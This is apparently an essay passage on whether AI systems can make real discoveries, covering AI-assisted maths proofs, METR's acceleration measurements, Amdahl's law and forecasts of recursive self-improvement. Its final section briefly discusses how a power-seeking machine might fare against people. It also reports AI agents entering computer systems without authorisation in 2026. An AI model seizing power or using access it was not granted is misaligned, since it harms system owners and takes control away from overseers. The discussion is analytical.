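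Gowers proposes measuring a proof's depth by the shortest series of hints that would let experts rebuild it. A series of k yes-or-no hints saves about 2^k attempts, because an expert without hints could try every combination. Ten hints would save about a thousand attempts, and thirty would save about a billion. "Look for a counterexample" counts as one hint, or a little more because it is surprising. Gowers guesses that the unit distance proof needs only a short series, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related problem, which brought several unexpected ideas into the field, would need a longer one. He at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn it had found a counterexample, since he could imagine a machine doing that by trying many things and getting lucky.

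He doesn't claim this is how it happened. He would have recommended the paper to one of the best mathematics journals without hesitation. Shankar goes further and credits the model with "original ingenious ideas".

Whether the model invented a technique matters a good deal for mathematics, but much less for the argument about associative thought. Mednick defined creative thinking as combining remote elements in a useful way, and Fokas complained that AI cannot connect very different topics. On either account, the elements themselves can already be well known. Swanson, for example, connected fish oil to Raynaud's using existing findings about each.

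Melanie Matchett Wood gives a different reason for caution. She thinks a suitable group of experts would have found the counterexample if they had worked on the problem for as long as they spent studying the model's answer. But without the model, nobody had a reason to assemble them. She also notes that the announcement omits all the times an AI system has wrongly claimed a proof.

The result was probably not a fluke. Within days, Liu reports, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that reached the same central approach after fifteen rounds of exploration without internet access. That run produced a draft rather than a checked proof, and the system's designers already knew that a machine could solve the problem.

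The proof is secure. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a translation of it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The 14,831-line translation assumes only two earlier theorems without proving them. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems within a few days.

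### Later claims

Claims have since appeared faster than mathematicians can read them. The table gives their status in November 2026 according to Liu, except for the certification of the Riemann proof, which the Lean community announced separately. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and "blow-up" means that a solution becomes infinite in finite time.

| Date | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
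| July | Claude Fable 5 helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions | A computer check confirmed it within a day; the two-dimensional case, which matters most to experts, remains open |
| August | OpenAI's Astra solved ten open problems | All ten have Lean proofs; some researchers suspect that key ideas came from their unpublished work |
| September | OpenAI proved blow-up for Navier–Stokes with an added force | It has a Lean proof; critics dispute the credit and whether the Lean version matches the claim |
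| October | An OpenAI model wrote 722 manuscripts | About half were unverified at release; within days OpenAI withdrew three and revised fourteen |
| November | Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis | The Lean community has certified the proof |
| November | Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, with heavy use of AI, proved blow-up for Navier–Stokes without the force | Nobody has checked it independently, and the numerical part is unpublished |

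The 722 manuscripts give some idea of the success rate Wood wanted to know. They belong to 372 groups of related results and came from about 4,000 attempted problems. If each group answers one problem, the model produced at least one manuscript for about one problem in eleven, counting any with mistakes. Liu's group ran its checking program on eleven of OpenAI's preprints and found mistakes in all of them. However, Liu helped build the program and has an interest in its success, and some of the mistakes may be easy to fix.

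The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous problem on the list. It concerns the zeta function, which also appears in the identity that Fokas gave as an example of human thought at its most associative. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the important zeros of this function lie on a single line. If he was right, we can know how closely we can estimate the number of primes below any given number. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean.

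No human could read that much, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, so confidence in the proof rests on software. The main danger with a Lean proof is that it may prove a slightly different statement from the one claimed. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with the standard version in Lean's mathematical library, and ran the proof through several checkers. They declared "full confidence" in it the next day. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance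 by mathematicians.

There is very good evidence that the proof is correct, but much less about how Claude contributed to it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) gives one specific contribution, a suggestion about how long to make a chain of constructions called theta lifts. Alpöge is describing his employer's product, and he admits that he has not mastered some of the mathematics involved. Until people understand the proof, they can't say whether it depends on a distant connection or on a great deal of careful work. The unit distance proof is better evidence on that question, because nine mathematicians analysed it in detail.

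### Can a system that learns from examples discover anything?

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, has long doubted that imitation leads to discovery. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he asked for machines that can discover as we can, "not which contain what we have discovered". He and David Silver developed the point in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Supervised learning trains a system to match examples that people have provided. People can't provide examples of what they have not yet found, so a system has to try things and observe the results to gain new knowledge.

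This is a strong argument against expecting discoveries from imitation alone, but developers now also train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, mentions this change in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) as one possible reason Patel's question went out of date so quickly. If that is right, Sutton was correct about what the earlier models were missing, and developers have begun to supply it. OpenAI describes the unit distance model only as a general-purpose reasoning model, so outsiders can't tell how much of its result came from trial and error and how much from the papers it was trained on.

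Both this kind of training and discovery itself work best where results are easy to check. A wrong proof fails at a specific line. To test Swanson's idea, doctors had to give patients twelve capsules a day for weeks, and the answer was still uncertain afterward. A machine that proposes a thousand connections is much more useful to someone who can discard the bad ones by computer than to someone who needs a thousand clinical trials. Wood worries about checking even in mathematics, where she expects it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one.

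Easy checking doesn't fully explain the unit distance result, however. Alon and colleagues report that the model produced the mathematics in one go, and OpenAI says the model had no surrounding software to search through proof strategies. The model had to identify a promising idea by itself. Machines also had less help in another test, First Proof. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians released ten unpublished lemmas from their current research. Liu reports that, after expert review, an OpenAI model was found to have solved about five, and a majority of assessors accepted six solutions from Google DeepMind's system Aletheia.

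### Who chose the problem?

In all these cases, people supplied the question. Erdős posed the unit distance problem, and OpenAI's staff included it in a collection they gave to the model. Wording such a problem can also take skill. Quanta Magazine reports that Erdős was sometimes ambiguous, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each problem for his site. METR warns that a simple prompt can hide a lot of expertise, because experts may have chosen the problem, shaped the training or checked the answer.

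According to Daniel Litt, mathematicians follow their curiosity to a few questions and try to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous results from AI have come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. This matters for associative thought because a stated problem is already a cue. Nobody had listed Swanson's question about fish oil as a problem to solve, whereas the model started with a stated problem about points in a plane. It had to connect that problem to number fields, but nobody expected it to start with number fields and find that they might be useful for arranging points.

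This limits what the evidence covers, though the limit may not last. Gowers guesses that AI will soon become good at building theories, framing definitions and asking interesting questions. It is also a weaker objection than it seems to the claim that machines connected distant ideas. Most mathematicians work on problems that someone else posed, and Guth and Katz made a discovery even though Erdős had asked the question first.

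### Has discovery sped up?

If machines are making useful connections, discoveries should eventually become more frequent. METR looked for a change around January 2026 in every data series it could find.

The clearest rise is in reports of software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. People reported 9 in the program cURL in all of 2025 and 36 by 24 June 2026. For OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, reports rose from 6 to 39 by early August, and METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of those. Reports of flaws that attackers have used grew much more slowly.

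Mathematics has probably sped up too, but the change is harder to measure. The number of new combinatorics preprints rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, which shows that people are writing more but not necessarily discovering more. METR looked at five well-known lists of open problems and counted three problems that people had solved with AI in 2026. It calls this weak evidence, and the count predates the autumn's claims.

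METR found no clear acceleration in the third area, improvements to algorithms. It followed seven measures, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the theoretical number of steps needed to multiply large matrices. AI contributed to two of the seven, but neither trend changed noticeably. This counts against the idea that machines make discoveries wherever checking is easy, because a computer can test a faster program or a stronger chess engine with very little human help. METR suggests other explanations, including that people may have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities, that some problems may suit language models better than others, and that AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret. It also warns that AI agents collected and analysed the data, so some mistakes probably remain.

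Even a sharp rise in the total would not show whether machines had connected distant ideas, because a program can add to the total by checking every line of cURL for a familiar kind of mistake.

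## Would a lasting human advantage stop machines from surpassing people?

Whether a lasting human advantage in flexible association would stop machines from surpassing people depends on what "surpass" means and on how much the work in question needs that ability. A program that checks code line by line, for example, may find flaws that a much more imaginative person would miss. This casts doubt on the last step of the argument against machines, which holds that they cannot surpass people without flexible associative thought.

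### Three meanings of "surpass"

In the most demanding sense, machines surpass people only if they are better at every mental ability. The statistician I. J. Good described such a machine in 1965 and pointed out that it could design a better one, since designing machines is a mental activity. If people stayed ahead in flexible association, no machine would fit Good's description, but that conclusion only repeats the premise that people stay ahead at something. It is also little guide to what would happen, since a machine could design better machines than any engineer and still be worse than a poet at metaphor.

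Machines could also surpass people by being better at most valuable work, which is roughly how OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence. The argument then needs the further premise that most valuable work requires flexible association, which is doubtful. An accountant or a translator occasionally needs a surprising connection, but usually needs to know a great deal and make few mistakes. The premise could become more plausible, though, because if machines make routine work cheap, people will spend more of their money on what machines can't do.

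Finally, machines might be able to defeat people in a conflict, whether over money, computers or territory. The argument is weakest here, because the more inventive side often loses. A virus has no ideas and can still kill millions of people. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that machines will never rule the world because none can equal human intelligence, but this follows only if ruling the world requires human-level intelligence.

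### Getting the same result another way

A machine can sometimes make up for an ability it lacks with others it has in abundance. Deep Blue examined around 200 million chess positions a second, so it did not need a human player's feel for the board. Machines usually compensate in this way by combining wide recall, many attempts and reliable checking.

Many attempts can turn a small chance of success into a large one. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 1 per cent, that chance is 63 per cent for 100 attempts and 99 per cent for 500. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which overstates the chance for language models because they tend to repeat the same ideas. It also assumes that someone can recognise a success.

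Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an ordinary engineering problem in which testing substituted for intuition. A routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two or three days. An experienced engineer might have had a hunch about the cause, but Claude didn't need one because each test was easy to run and had a clear result.

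Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude can rewrite the program, run it, time it and try again. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the original program leaves.

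METR's experiment with a program that had little room left for improvement suggests that this warning is important. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, people had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. The Decoder reports that METR gave six AI models a late version of the program and up to $10,000 to spend, and that they made only small contributions. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, and note that several prominent observers think agents reach only the low-hanging fruit. But people also find the remaining improvements hard. METR estimated that they spent about 16 hours on each 1 per cent of improvement, and two leading contributors said that most of their time went into ideas that failed, so people were relying on many attempts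 too.

Substitution should fail where attempts are expensive and answers are hard to check. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is good, and a quick check accepts every good idea but also 1 per cent of the bad ones. About 11 in 1,000 will pass, and only one of those will be good. If each of the 11 then needs a clinical trial, as Swanson's idea about fish oil did, someone who could pick the right one first would have an advantage over the machine. But it isn't clear that people can do this, since about nine in ten drugs that reach human trials never win approval.

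Some results in AI research are easier to check than others. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI to help more with making a finished model run efficiently, which is easy to check, than with designing a new kind of network, which is hard to check.

### When the slow part sets the pace

Even if machines can substitute for people in most of a project, the rest may hold it back. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and machines can do 90 days' worth of that work 100 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9, but the other 10 remain, so the project takes 10.9 days and runs about 9 times faster. Computer engineers know the general rule as Amdahl's law:

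speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that machines speed up, and s is how many times faster they do it.

| Share that machines speed up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If choosing a problem or abandoning a bad approach takes a tenth of a project's time and only people can do it, no machine can make the project more than 10 times faster. This is a much better argument for a limit than the claim that machines can't surpass people because they can't think flexibly. But it limits the speed of progress, not how far progress can go. A laboratory that worked 9 times faster would still do 90 years of research in ten years.

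The limit also depends on the human share of the work staying the same, and Anthropic's experience suggests that it can change. When Claude began to write most of the company's code, human review became the new bottleneck. Anthropic then moved part of this work, which had seemed to belong to the human share, to an automated reviewer. In a test on old code changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website.

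An organisation can also reorganise a task so that it needs less human judgement. For example, a researcher with enough computers to run fifty experiments instead of one can choose them less carefully and rely more on the results.

In the 100-day example, people go from doing 10 per cent of the work to taking up 92 per cent of the time, although they do the same work as before. A visitor to the laboratory afterwards would see people waiting for other people and might conclude that machines had changed little. The importance of human judgement in such a laboratory is therefore poor evidence that machines are doing badly.

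### How much of AI research do people still do?

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish measurements of how much of their research AI does. Anthropic uses a scale from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where it works without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading (AL4) means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work measured reached AL5, which would have required Claude to identify a problem as well as solve it and put the solution into use.

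OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. People still set OpenAI's research priorities, and high-level planning makes up very little of what the agents write.

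The reported gains become smaller as the measure becomes broader. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March survey of 130 of the company's research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. But according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had sped up its research significantly, but probably had not yet doubled its speed.

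Amdahl's law would explain this pattern. If AI really makes some tasks 4 times faster and the whole is less than twice as fast, those tasks make up less than two-thirds of the work. A simpler explanation is that staff overestimate how much AI helps them, which Anthropic suspects is partly true. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, criticised the sample size and framing of an earlier staff survey and said people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmark scores may not reflect real automation either. They propose measures such as the share of research spending that goes on capital.

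Anthropic says that people still have an advantage in deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach has reached a dead end. Recognising a dead end is a clear case of flexibility, and the company has tried to measure something close to it. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. It favoured the best model of November 2025 over the person 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

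These results can't show that Claude has better judgement than people, because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong. When Anthropic chose 127 moments when people had made a good decision, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If a researcher's decisions were split evenly between the two kinds, Mythos Preview's suggestions would win about 42 per cent of the time. But a model can help someone who is stuck without having better judgement than people. A partner with different habits might have helped Bilalić's chess players get past their first idea.

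### Could the improvement feed itself?

Machines that speed up AI research could help produce better machines, which would speed it up further. I. J. Good thought this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it may not, because ideas can become harder to find and some part of the process may not speed up. They worked out how strong this feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or computer chips.

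Cunningham and colleagues' condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1. The first is the return on research. Training methods have become about 3 times as efficient each year, and research effort has grown at about the same rate, so they set this number at 1, meaning that each doubling of efficiency has taken a doubling of effort. The second is how much a better model adds to research effort, which they measure per point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. The third is how much efficiency improves the models. They estimate it at 6.5, which means that a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

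For the product to exceed 1, each point must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If AI has since made researchers 4 times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, the gain is about 9 per cent per point, because 1.09^16 is about 4. The product of the three numbers is then about 0.6. This resembles Turing's subcritical pile, in which each disturbance leads to a smaller one. Without more people or chips, progress would continue but slow down.

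Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. If the true gain is less than twofold, each point adds only about 4 per cent. But an average over 16 points might not show a recent rise. If the first 8 points had added nothing and the last 8 had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 19 per cent, well above the threshold. The researchers believe that the effect is growing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Progress also continues below the threshold, since companies keep buying chips and hiring people, partly with revenue from better models.

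Cunningham and colleagues also describe how AI could accelerate in only some areas. Machines might become extremely good at tasks that a computer can check, including those that make AI more efficient, while improving slowly at work that depends on judgement or experience of the world. People would then keep a real advantage, but machines could still change mathematics and software completely.

### What optimists and sceptics expect

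Anthropic is optimistic mainly because AI research seldom depends on great insights. Researchers usually make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic cites Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1 per cent inspiration and 99 per cent perspiration. If research time were divided the same way, automating the 99 per cent could make research up to 100 times faster. Anthropic also thinks good research judgement may be another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire.

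Readers of the newsletter Understanding AI debated how much insight science needs. One who works with scientists estimated that deep insight makes up about 0.1 per cent of the job. Another replied that even repeating a published experiment can require a visit from someone in the original laboratory, because the paper leaves out the tricks that made the experiment work. These are only anecdotes, but if the reply is right, human scientists may have an advantage that has little to do with distant associations, because they know things that nobody has written down.

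Forecasts vary widely, partly because they concern different events. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. In an August 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that "effective compute", which combines computing power with better methods, would be growing 3 times as fast by 2029. Forecasters with a good record gave 8 per cent. The study predates most of the evidence above.

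OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial interest in making their systems sound powerful. However, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has described growing dangers from faster progress and hopes the industry will slow down. Such statements would make poor advertising, so the company's expectations are probably sincere, though they could still be wrong.

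Sceptics have different reasons for their doubts. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long argued that predicting text will not lead to human-level intelligence. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed that machines instead learn how the world behaves, largely by observing it, and use this knowledge to predict the results of their actions before they act. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks are unreliable when a situation differs too much from their training, and need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. The failures with invented alphabets partly support his view, but the later scores on unfamiliar games count against it.

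Neither LeCun nor Marcus claims that people will keep their advantage for ever. Both recommend another way to build machines, so if they are right, the advantage lasts until someone makes such a method work. Anthropic similarly says that good judgement might not come from more data and computing power, in which case progress could stall until someone has a new idea. Shortages of chips, electricity or useful data could also slow progress, whatever machines can do in principle.

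### Does human flexibility protect people?

Some people find the argument against machines reassuring because they expect human ingenuity to defeat any machine that became dangerous, and this expectation has some basis. A machine that tried to seize power would face an unprecedented situation, and it might get only one attempt, because a failure would reveal its intentions. Substitution works badly under these conditions. People who could improvise would have an advantage if they noticed the danger in time and still controlled something important.

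Other conflicts suit machines much better. An attacker trying to break into computers can make thousands of attempts with little effort and knows at once when one succeeds. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an effort to find flaws in important software, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious ones. Repairing flaws, rather than finding them, then became the bottleneck. A slow human step limits how fast machines can advance in research, but in defence it can leave people exposed, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for the repair.

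Speed can also outweigh better ideas. A strong chess player would lose to a much weaker one who made ten moves for each of theirs. Machines can also cause harm before they are more creative than people. AI agents entered real computer systems without authorisation in 2026, as Ghaffary notes of OpenAI's models in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.
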